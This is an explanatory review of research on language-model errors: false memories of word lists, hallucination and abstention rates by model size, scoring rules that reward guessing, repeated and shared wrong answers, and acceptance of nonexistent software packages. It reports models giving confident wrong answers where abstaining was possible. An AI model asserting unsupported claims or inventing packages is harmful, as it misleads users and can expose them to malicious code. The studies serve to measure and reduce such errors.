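Positive values favour "old" and negative values favour "new". For false pairs, the average rose from about −4.7, or odds of roughly 110 to 1 against "old", to about 0, or even odds. The model still recognised the true pairs, but the false pairs now resembled them because both consisted of names that appeared throughout the list. The rate of false acceptances also rose as the test went on and the prompt grew longer, from 13 percent at the beginning to 65 percent at the end.

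People make this mistake too. Cao and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which false acceptances rose from 9 to 22 percent as the number of facts about each item increased from one to four. But this mistake differs from falsely remembering *sleep*. The names in the language-model experiment were invented, so the model had no prior knowledge of how they were related, and the errors came from overlap within the prompt. That experiment used one model, so it does not show whether larger models make more or fewer of these errors.

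### Accepting words by similarity

On the same kind of word lists, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, report a rate of false memory close to the human one. Their test used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A program called an embedding model produces them, and texts with related meanings get similar numbers. The usual measure for comparing two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

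similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adds the results. The bottom divides by the embeddings' lengths, so only their direction affects the similarity. Two embeddings that point the same way have a similarity of 1.

Barman and colleagues computed embeddings for 24 DRM lists with the model BGE-large. They accepted a test word if its similarity to the studied material reached 0.82. By this rule, they accepted 14 of the 24 critical lures (58.3 percent) and no unrelated words. They put the human rate for lures at about 55 percent.

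A rule like this has to accept lures before unrelated words as its threshold falls. On the *sleep* list, the studied words had a similarity of 1.000, since each matches itself exactly. The lure had 0.821 and unrelated words had 0.672. The lure scores higher than unrelated words because DRM lists consist of words closely associated with the lure, and embedding models give associated words similar numbers. Any threshold between those two scores will therefore produce a false memory of *sleep* but none of an unrelated word.

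The closeness to the human rate means less than it seems to because it depends on the threshold. Barman and colleagues chose 0.82 because it accepted no unrelated words, not to match people, and they acknowledge that this is a convention. Every higher threshold would also have excluded the unrelated words while accepting no more lures, and usually fewer. For example, a threshold of 0.84 would still have accepted every studied word but rejected the lures for the *sleep*, *needle*, *rough* and *sweet* lists, which had similarities between 0.819 and 0.835.

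The similarity scores separate studied words from lures perfectly, since only a studied word scores 1.000. The threshold discards this information. In the formula, the rule sets *V* to zero, so false memory depends only on *G*.

Barman and colleagues conclude that people and machines share this failure because both organize information by meaning. Their more general finding is sound. Over a wide range of thresholds, lures are accepted more often than unrelated words, so a system that decides by similarity alone will be prone to this error. This matters for software that searches documents by comparing embeddings. By contrast, a language model answering a question about a list can check the words themselves. No language model answered questions in this DRM test, and the test used only one embedding model, so it cannot show whether model size affects the error.

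### Answering without the exact words

In some newer language models, called hybrids, researchers can delete the exact memory of a word list and still ask whether a word was on it. An ordinary model keeps a record of every token in the prompt, which attention can search. A hybrid model also keeps a running state, a fixed-size summary that it updates with each new token. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave hybrid models a list, deleted either the record or the running state, and then asked whether the exact word *sleep* had been on the list.

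They used 100 DRM lists of eight to ten words. For comparison, they asked about an unrelated word after 100 other lists, and about a word that really was present after 100 more. With both kinds of memory intact, none of the six main models accepted a single critical lure, and they accepted 97 to 100 percent of the words that were present. With only the running state, the results were very different:

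| Model | Critical lures accepted | Unrelated words accepted | Words on the list accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 29% | 1% | 48% |
| Falcon-H1, 3 billion | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1, 7 billion | 99% | 18% | 99% |
| Falcon-H1, 34 billion | 72% | 0% | 100% |

The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted *sleep* and words like it almost as often as words that had been on the list, but it rejected nearly all unrelated words, so a general tendency to answer yes can't explain the result. The running state seems to preserve what a list was about but not which words were on it, which is close to having gist memory without verbatim memory. In a separate test, none of these models could use the running state alone to retrieve a value from a small dictionary in the prompt.

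Afendulev and colleagues advise more caution about the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model, which tended to answer yes more broadly. Their warning applies mainly to the condition in which the model kept the full record but lost the running state. It then accepted 60 percent of critical lures and 56 percent of unrelated words, so association had little to do with its errors. With only the running state, it accepted 99 percent of critical lures and 18 percent of unrelated words, and correcting for the 18 percent hardly lowers the estimate of false memory.

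Lure acceptance did not rise steadily with model size. Among the Qwen models, it was about the same at 4 and 9 billion parameters and much lower at 27 billion. Among the Falcon models, it rose and then fell. The figures for the largest model in each family are less certain because they come from one set of lists instead of three. The largest Qwen model also accepted fewer than half of the words on the list, so its low rate for lures may partly reflect a greater tendency to answer no.

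Deleting part of a model's memory may also disrupt it in other ways. A model that keeps the full record should easily reject critical lures such as *sleep*, and the two smaller Qwen models almost always did. But in this condition the largest Qwen model accepted 29 percent of critical lures and 20 percent of unrelated words, and the largest Falcon model accepted 32 percent and 11 percent. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that deletion puts a model into a state it does not normally reach, so they also used a second method, which combines the record from one prompt with the running state from another. Both parts then come from real text. With this method, the model took facts from the record and the language of its answer from the running state. They did not use it on the DRM lists, however, so it supports the general division of labour between the record and the running state more than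 it supports the false-memory figures.

A model with only its running state can confuse words by form as well as by meaning. In another test, the lists contained pairs such as *sunflower* and *moonlight*, and the question was about *sunlight*, which combines parts of both. With only the running state, the smallest Qwen model accepted 32 percent of such words. It accepted 18 percent when only the first part had appeared on the list and 5 percent when only the second had. The youngest children in DRM experiments make a somewhat similar error when they add words that rhyme with those on the list.

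### Memory of the prompt and knowledge in the parameters

A chatbot asked to name the club where Oasis first played relies on parametric knowledge, because the answer isn't in the prompt. A DRM list in the prompt instead tests memory for words the model has just been given. De Langis and colleagues similarly treat what a model learned in training as its long-term memory, separate from the working memory their tasks measure.

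A language model can recall text in its prompt much more accurately than text it was trained on. A model with 7 billion parameters can repeat 50 digits from its prompt without a mistake. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, had memorized at least 1 percent of its training text. The argument from children's memory depends on whether exact memory in the parameters grows as fast as general knowledge. A test in which the model can look up the answer in its prompt doesn't measure this. A model that never wrongly accepts *sleep* as a word from the list may still give a plausible wrong answer about a Norwegian port.

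The hybrid models' high error rates do not settle the question either. Their running state, like a model's parameters, holds a compressed form of far more text than it can reproduce. But the running state comes from a single pass through the prompt, while training can expose a model to the same fact hundreds of times, and models store repeated facts best.

A DRM test of parametric knowledge would put the lists into the training text. Researchers could write documents that assign lists of related words to named people, include them in the training of several models that differ only in size, and later ask whether *sleep* was on a particular person's list, without showing the document again. They would need to ask about unrelated words to correct for a tendency to answer yes, and to repeat the documents different numbers of times to vary exact memory. If larger models accepted more lures after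 the same number of exposures, that would be a full developmental reversal. The overshadowing experiments by Zhang and colleagues are closer to this design than any of the DRM tests, because the competing statements were in the training text, and errors increased with model size.

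## How often larger models give wrong answers

Larger models answer more questions correctly, but they do not necessarily give fewer wrong answers, because models can also decline to answer. Researchers use two main measures of wrong answers, and a larger model can do better than a smaller one on the first and worse on the second.

### Two measures of error

The first measure is wrong answers as a share of all questions. The second is wrong answers as a share of missed questions, meaning every question the model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. In this invented example, a small and a large model take the same 100-question test:

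| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong | 40 | 32 |
| Abstained | 40 | 8 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 40% | 32% |
| Wrong answers as a share of missed questions | 50% | 80% |

The large model gives fewer wrong answers in total because it knows more. However, it gives a wrong answer to 32 of the 40 questions it misses, while the small model abstains on half of the 80 it misses. A simple formula links the two measures:

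wrong share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × wrong share of missed questions

The share of questions a model answers wrongly is the share it fails to answer correctly times the share of those on which it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. This is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 for the small model and 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 for the large one. Greater knowledge lowers the first factor, and abstaining less raises the second. If the large model had answered only 30 of 100 questions correctly and still answered 80 percent of the rest wrongly, it would have made 56 errors, compared with the small model's 40.

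Neither measure gives the chance that an answer is wrong when a model chooses to answer. In the example, that chance is 67 percent for the small model (40 of 60 answers) and 35 percent for the large one (32 of 92).

### Models released up to 2023

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten came from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from the BigScience research community's open BLOOM family. The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, solve anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another city, answer multiple-choice science questions, and carry out practical tasks such as rearranging an agenda.

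The researchers worded each task in 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers, which they classified as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals and text that did not answer the question.

The share of correct answers rose with the amount of computation used in training, which depends on both the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from. The share of incorrect answers did not fall, and it rose considerably among the "raw" models, which had only learned to predict text. Wrong answers also made up a growing share of the questions that models failed to answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues call this tendency ultracrepidarianism, from an old word for giving opinions on things one knows nothing about.

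This is weaker evidence of growing overconfidence than it seems, because the raw models' avoidant answers tended to be text that nobody could interpret as an answer. A small model that responds to a sum with unrelated words has not recognized that the sum is too hard for it. If a larger model writes a wrong number instead, this count records more errors, although the model has come closer to doing the task.

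In the LLaMA and BLOOM families, nine of the raw models have a counterpart of the same size that developers trained further to follow instructions. These counterparts avoided far fewer questions than the raw models and gave many more incorrect answers. When they did avoid a question, they more often replied with a form of "I don't know," but this improvement was too small to make up for the drop in avoidance. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question.

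Abstaining is most useful on hard questions, but the models abstained hardly any more often as difficulty increased. They also continued to fail on some easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues then asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. According to SiliconANGLE's *Study* (2024), a news report on the research, people misjudged answers about 10 percent of the time on easy questions and 40 percent on hard ones, often by accepting an incorrect answer. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to many of the anagrams, which anyone can check by comparing the letters. These figures compare questions by difficulty rather than models by size, so they do not show that errors become harder to spot as models grow.

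Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation that most of the people who judged the answers were not experts. Outside experts raised other objections in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a data researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, doubted that many people use language models for anagrams or additions. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, pointed out that the journal had received the paper in June 2023. He tried the paper's examples on OpenAI's newer o1-preview, which reasons in steps before answering, and it did much better on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

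In a separate document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of what they call anecdotal examples of o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other newer models making the same kinds of mistake. Hand-picked examples can show that a problem persists, but not whether it has become rarer.

The models in the main study are now several generations old, so its results are best read as describing how the first chatbots developed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the trend may reflect developers' aims at the time. Developers wanted high scores and helpful-looking answers, and further training usually penalized answers that hedged.

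### Newer models on questions that call for an answer

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in three-question conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Except in programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automated judge searched the web for the source and read it. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist, the model had misidentified it, or it did not support the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that were hallucinations. In programming, it is the share of responses that contained an invented software package, function or similar item.

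| Subject | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 77.3% | 63.5% | 52.8% | 67.1% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| Research papers | 96.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Medical guidelines | 95.3% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Programming | 71.0% | 54.7% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 37.2% | 25.7% |
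| Average | 85.1% | 75.9% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 65.6% | 60.0% |

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of these models, but each company's models appear here from smallest to largest. The average rate falls with each step up in size. The improvement is large for legal cases and programming but much smaller for research papers and medical guidelines, where even the largest models failed on more than four in five claims.

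These percentages overstate how often the models made false statements. A true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 60 percent does not mean that most of what Opus wrote was untrue. The judge also made mistakes. It agreed with human reviewers about whether a source supported the text on 88 percent of claims, while two human reviewers agreed with each other on 92.5 percent. Such mistakes probably affect all the models similarly, so their ranking is more reliable than the exact rates.

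The test counts only claims that a model made, so it does not reward abstaining. It is similar to measuring the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which fell from 67 to 35 percent in the invented example even though the large model abstained less. The results are good evidence that larger models in these two families make a smaller proportion of unsupported claims. They don't show whether the larger models are better at recognizing when to make no claim.

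Other changes mattered as much as size. GPT-5.2, a newer version of GPT-5, had an average rate of 58.8 percent. That is 13 points lower than GPT-5, about the same as the difference between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5. Access to web search lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 60 to 30 percent. Intermediate reasoning lowered the rate for GPT-5 by 7 points but made no meaningful difference for DeepSeek.

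Outside programming, the models also made more unsupported claims later in a conversation. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. Chakrabarti (2026) reports in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that errors build up faster within the answers of larger models, so comparing short answers may understate the effect of size.

### Newer models that may abstain

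In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions to see when the models would abstain. Some questions were about invented artworks and research papers, and others were about real but obscure ones. The models usually abstained on the invented items and more often gave wrong answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item appears in the training text enough to prompt a guess but too little to support a correct answer. OpenAI's example of a model that knows some Māori illustrates the same point. If they are right, a larger model could make more errors than a smaller one on subjects the smaller one knows nothing about.

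Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, has measured abstention on a much larger scale. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models have no web access and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

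The company's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of missed questions, with partially correct answers counted as missed. Multiplying it by the share of questions missed gives wrong answers as a share of all questions, which the last column shows for four models from 2025:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers as a share of missed questions | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
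|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% |

The 48 percent figure for Opus comes from the company's announcement of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2025), and the other figures come from the paper. The announcement puts Haiku slightly higher than the paper does, at 28 percent, and also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48 percent.

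Haiku, the smallest Claude model, answered less than half as many questions correctly as Opus but made fewer errors on both measures. In HalluHard, by contrast, it was the worst of the three Claude models. These results are compatible because HalluHard required supported claims, while Omniscience let Haiku avoid errors by abstaining on most of the questions it couldn't answer. Opus 4.1 was also an older version, so size may not explain the whole difference between it and Haiku. But Sonnet 4.5, a larger model of the same version as Haiku, also gave wrong answers instead of abstaining on a much larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

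Haiku made fewer errors than Opus, but it may not be the more useful model. The test's overall score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. Opus scored about 5 and Haiku about −6, because Opus's extra correct answers outnumbered its extra errors. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested.

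A model's size predicts its accuracy much better than it predicts how often the model declines to answer. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Artificial Analysis found that accuracy on its test correlates strongly with model size, while the hallucination rate does not. Llama 3.1 had a low hallucination rate despite its 405 billion parameters, and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with only 9 billion, scored better overall than some much larger models. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 made about 10 more errors per 100 questions.

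A hallucination rate that counts only the questions a model failed to answer correctly can be much higher than the share of all questions it gets wrong. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91 percent for this Google model, which doesn't mean that nine in ten of its answers were false. If a model with that rate answered half the questions correctly, it would get 45 or 46 percent of all questions wrong.

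Accuracy has since risen considerably. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a harder version of the test, without the questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. Different models also led the two measures earlier in the year, when Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 highest for accuracy and Grok 4.20 lowest for hallucination rate.

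Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent of the questions correctly and had a published overall score of 46, which implies that it got about 22 percent wrong. That is roughly 69 percent of the questions it did not answer correctly. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which imply that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Fable answered more questions correctly than Carbon but made more than four times as many errors.

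Argon abstained even more. It made very few errors, yet its overall score was no higher than Fable's, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Neither company has published the sizes of these models, so the results cannot show the effect of size. But they show that a model can have extensive knowledge and still make few errors if it abstains often enough.

### Why training and scoring matter

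The paper behind OpenAI's account of hallucination, by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, traces errors to both the initial and the later training of a model. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the paper proves a lower limit on the error rate after initial training. When the amount of training text is large and each question has many possible wrong answers, the limit is approximately:

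error rate ≥ *s* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The other term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and it is usually small after initial training. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

The number of parameters does not appear in this limit. A larger model may make fewer errors than a smaller one because it retains more of the facts in its training text. But if both are trained on the same text and their probabilities are equally accurate, neither can go below the limit.

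Later training can reduce errors further by teaching a model to abstain. In OpenAI's example, a program with a calculator and a fixed database of answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. The paper argues that developers have little reason to train models this way, because the usual tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing never lowers its expected score. Of ten popular tests reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

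OpenAI proposes stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above 90 percent. The overall Omniscience score subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. A model with 60 percent confidence should therefore answer on Omniscience but abstain when the threshold is 0.9.

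The argument proves that common scoring rules reward guessing. Whether they caused any particular model to guess depends on how much developers train their models to do well on tests that use these rules, which the paper does not measure.

Better evidence supports the broader claim that training affects how often a model abstains. OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly, got 75 percent wrong and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly, got 26 percent wrong and abstained on 52 percent. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, o4-mini gave wrong answers to 99 percent and gpt-5-thinking-mini to 33 percent. Their accuracy was similar, so greater knowledge can't explain why the newer model made only about a third as many errors.

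Intermediate reasoning can't fully explain the difference either, since both models use it. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the test, *Introducing SimpleQA*, suggested that reasoning might help models recognize what they don't know, because the company's o1 models declined to answer more often than models without reasoning. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, almost never declined.

Later training can also affect errors in ways that have little to do with test scores. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training that gave their answers a warmer tone. Error rates rose by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge questions and 8.6 points on medical ones. The training did not change the models' size, so size could not have caused the increase.

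Artificial Analysis now gives language models credit for avoiding wrong answers in its main ranking, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. Accuracy on Omniscience contributes 10 percent of the total score. Another 5 percent depends on how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 40. It earns 6 points for accuracy and the full 5 for avoiding wrong answers. If it guesses on those 40 instead and gets 4 right, its accuracy points rise to 6.4, but it loses all 5 points for avoiding wrong answers. The same guesses would have improved its result on a test scored only for accuracy.

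## Whether the remaining errors are repeated and plausible

A count of wrong answers shows how often a model is wrong, but not what its errors are like. People who say that a model's errors are "not random" may mean that the errors are repeated, with the model giving the same wrong answer each time someone asks, or that the wrong answers are plausible.

An error can be plausible without being repeated, and vice versa. A chatbot gave three different dates when OpenAI asked it for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. All three were plausible, because a person can be born on any day of the year. If a model answered "bananas" every time someone asked what the fictional Norwegian port of Halvik exported, the error would be repeated but implausible to anyone who knows a little about Norway.

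Whether an error repeats also depends on the model's settings. A model that always selects the most likely next word gives the same answer each time it gets the same question, so all its errors repeat. Researchers who study repeated errors therefore keep some randomness in how the model selects words and ask each question several times.

### Errors that a model repeats

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) asked four models factual questions from three public collections, three times each, and examined the questions that a model got wrong every time. They counted an error as repeated if at least two of the answers agreed, and as varying if all three differed. For example, one model answered "baseball" three times when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, although he is a footballer. The same model answered "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors" when asked who composed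 *The Mission*, which was Ennio Morricone.

The proportion of repeated errors depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. The main test compared the answers' words, while a stricter one used a program to check whether each answer implied the other. The table shows ranges across the three collections of questions.

| Model | Repeated errors, comparing words | Repeated errors, stricter test |
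|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, 8 billion | 65–77% | 20–44% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59–77% | 23–42% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62–67% | 37–56% |
| Dream, 7 billion | 16–30% | 7–20% |

These models are all about the same size, so the experiment can't show whether repetition changes as models grow, but it does show how much models of similar size can differ. LLaDA and Dream both gave only wrong answers to 347 questions. On 181 of these, only LLaDA repeated itself, and on 17, only Dream did. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, and Dream gave three different titles. Someone comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of size.

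Some of the repeated "errors" were closer to abstentions than to false statements. In one published example, Llama replied three times that there are several St George's Cathedrals and that it could not determine which one the question meant. Repeated abstention was rare in LLaDA and Dream, where it was the main behaviour on at most 2.2 percent of the questions that both models got wrong.

*The Detectability Gap* doesn't explain why some errors repeat. On one collection of questions, Darshan and colleagues tested whether the popularity of a question's subject predicted which errors a model would repeat, and found no evidence that it did.

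*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. On a set of science questions, the number of varying errors fell sharply as the models grew, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors.

The number of repeated errors can stay steady as models get larger even if the errors themselves change. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's repeated errors but repeat one wrong answer to other questions that the smaller model answered differently each time. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to track individual questions across model sizes.

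Chakrabarti predicts another change in the make-up of errors, this time while a model is writing an answer. At each step, the analysis compares the probabilities that the model and a reference model give to possible next words. If δ is the difference between them on a logarithmic scale, its average square has two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The first part is a consistent gap between the models, and the second is how much that gap varies between candidate words. Chakrabarti predicts that the second part makes up a growing share as models get larger. Once the model selects a word, however, everything it writes afterwards must follow from it, so a gap that varied between candidates becomes fixed. The prediction is compatible with the finding about repeated errors because it concerns the choice of single words. A model can differ from the reference model very unevenly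 across candidate words and still give the same final answer most of the time.

### Wrong answers that different models share

Different models can also give the same wrong answer. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are systematically correlated across models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on a much larger scale, using published answers from two leaderboards. The leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions.

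Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and calculated how often the models chose the same wrong option. If a question has *k* options, two models that choose a wrong one at random will agree with probability 1/(*k* − 1). All the Helm questions have four options, so chance agreement is one in three. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten, and chance agreement across the whole set averages 12.7 percent.

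The models agreed far more often than that, averaging 60 percent on Helm and 42 percent on Hugging Face. If two models both ruled out the same wrong option on every Helm question and chose at random between the other two wrong options, they would agree only 50 percent of the time.

More accurate models shared wrong answers more often. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how agreement changes with one characteristic of the models while the others stay fixed. For two models from different companies on Helm, the regression implies 52 percent agreement if both are one standard deviation below average in accuracy, and 74 percent if both are one standard deviation above. The effect is much smaller on Hugging Face, where the corresponding figures are about 39 and 45 percent. They also cite a study by Goel and colleagues that adjusted for accuracy differently and found that more capable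 models make more similar mistakes.

Model size added almost nothing once the regression accounted for accuracy. Making both models one standard deviation larger raised expected agreement by about 0.3 percentage points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard that consistently gave sizes. Size could still affect agreement through accuracy, since larger models tend to be more accurate and the regression held accuracy fixed. The result suggests that a large model with poor accuracy shares only slightly more errors with other models because of its size.

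Accurate models also make their errors on harder questions than weak models do, and many of those questions may have one especially tempting wrong option. Agreement would then rise with accuracy even if the way models err on each question stayed the same. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise agreement, since two good models would give the same right answer and both be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong options may be closer to correct and that more accurate models may prefer them.

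That possibility connects shared errors to plausible ones. People who write multiple-choice tests usually try to include wrong options that would tempt someone with partial knowledge. If better models reject the silly options but still choose the tempting ones, their remaining errors are becoming more plausible. Agreement alone can't prove this, though, because models also share training text, designs and developers. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Agreement that close suggests a common origin more than a shared tendency to choose tempting options.

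### Requests for things that do not exist

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) used programming requests to compare errors that general knowledge should expose with errors that it would not. They wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy and gave them to 17 models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. The right response was usually to say that the request could not be met.

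In 118 of the requests, the user wants something that is theoretically impossible. One request was for a program that counts exactly how many different items appear in a data stream, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. Someone with a good general knowledge of computer science can work out that this is impossible.

Another group of requests named plausible software that doesn't exist. One asked how to use *dotenv-vault-lite*, supposedly a package (a ready-made piece of code) from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The name looks real, so a programmer would have to check the registry to find out that the package doesn't exist. Sixteen of the 17 models treated it as real. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied installation instructions, invented options and a security tip. Such errors can be dangerous because an attacker can register the invented name and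 wait for people to install the attacker's code.

The remaining requests included misspelled package names and altered versions of classic problems. Dasu and colleagues also wrote 91 control requests by making small edits to the others so that they could be satisfied. These controls would identify a model that refused everything.

They counted a response as a hallucination if it relied on something that doesn't exist or claimed something that cannot be true. They also counted responses in which the model warned the user and then wrote the code anyway. Of the responses to the unsatisfiable requests, 54 percent were hallucinations, 31 percent were refusals, and the rest were sound answers, such as using the correct spelling of a package. The models refused only one of the 1,547 control requests, so they were rarely overcautious.

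The table compares three size groups. Its last column is a calculation that assumes equal numbers of the two kinds of request.

| Model size | Models | Hallucinations on theoretical impossibilities | Hallucinations on plausible nonexistent software | Plausible software as a share of these errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84% | 88% | 51% |
| 14–32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 59% |
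| 80 billion and above | 5 | 32% | 61% | 66% |

Errors about theory fell by a factor of 2.6 in large models and errors about plausible software by only 1.4, so plausible software accounted for a larger share of the errors even though its error rate fell. Assuming equal numbers of requests of each kind makes little difference. The published rates imply that about 106 requests named plausible nonexistent software, and with the actual numbers its share of the errors rises from about 48 to 63 percent.

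The decline in hallucinations is also more certain for theoretical impossibilities than for plausible software. The rank correlation with model size was −0.71 for theoretical impossibilities, where −1 would mean that every larger model did better than every smaller one. For plausible software it was −0.47, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Even the group of largest models hallucinated 85 percent of the time on nonexistent packages for the programming languages JavaScript and Rust.

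#### Exceptions and other explanations

Several models don't fit the trend. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted all 22 of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages and hallucinated on 53 percent of all the unsatisfiable requests, compared with 37 percent for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, did much better, hallucinating on only 31 percent of the requests for plausible software. But on 28 of its 361 requests, including eight that it could have satisfied, it reasoned for so long that it reached its output limit before answering. When the researchers tried those 28 again with a limit eight times as high, five still ended without an answer.

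The models' age may account for part of the difference between the groups. The four smallest models date from 2023 or 2024, and the five largest from 2025 or 2026. Dasu and colleagues also ran the models of up to 32 billion parameters at reduced numerical precision, which may have worsened those models' results.

Comparisons within a model family are fairer, but the two available here give different results. Qwen2.5-Coder's overall hallucination rate fell from 69 percent at 7 billion parameters to 37 percent at 32 billion, while the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss was 46 percent at both 20 billion and 120 billion. The larger gpt-oss model hallucinated slightly less on theory (26 versus 30 percent) but no less on plausible software (80 versus 79 percent). The plausible share of its errors was therefore a little higher, even though its overall rate was the same.

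Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified the responses, with a note explaining why each request was unsatisfiable. It agreed with human labels on 94 percent of a sample of 138. That figure may be somewhat high, because one person labelled the sample and then reconsidered every case where the model had disagreed. Still, misclassification is unlikely to explain a fall from 84 to 32 percent. The finer classification of how models hallucinated is less reliable, with 67 percent agreement. It suggests that two-thirds of hallucinations came without any warning to the user, and that the models that hallucinated least were more likely to express doubt before writing the code anyway.

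#### Where the false names came from

Most of the false software names came from the requests, not the models. When a user mentions *dotenv-vault-lite*, the model has to notice that the package doesn't exist. The results therefore show how often models accept a plausible false name from someone else, but not how often they would invent one on their own. Accepting such a name is closer to a suggested false memory than to a child's spontaneous false memory of *sleep*.

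The control requests named only real things, so they give some idea of how often the models supplied errors themselves. Averaged across models, the published hallucination rate on these requests was about 11 percent in the smallest group and about 3 percent in each of the two larger groups. Most of the errors in the largest group came from MiniMax-M3, probably because its unfinished answers counted as hallucinations. Errors of this kind therefore became rarer with size, but nearly all of the improvement was between the smallest and middle groups.

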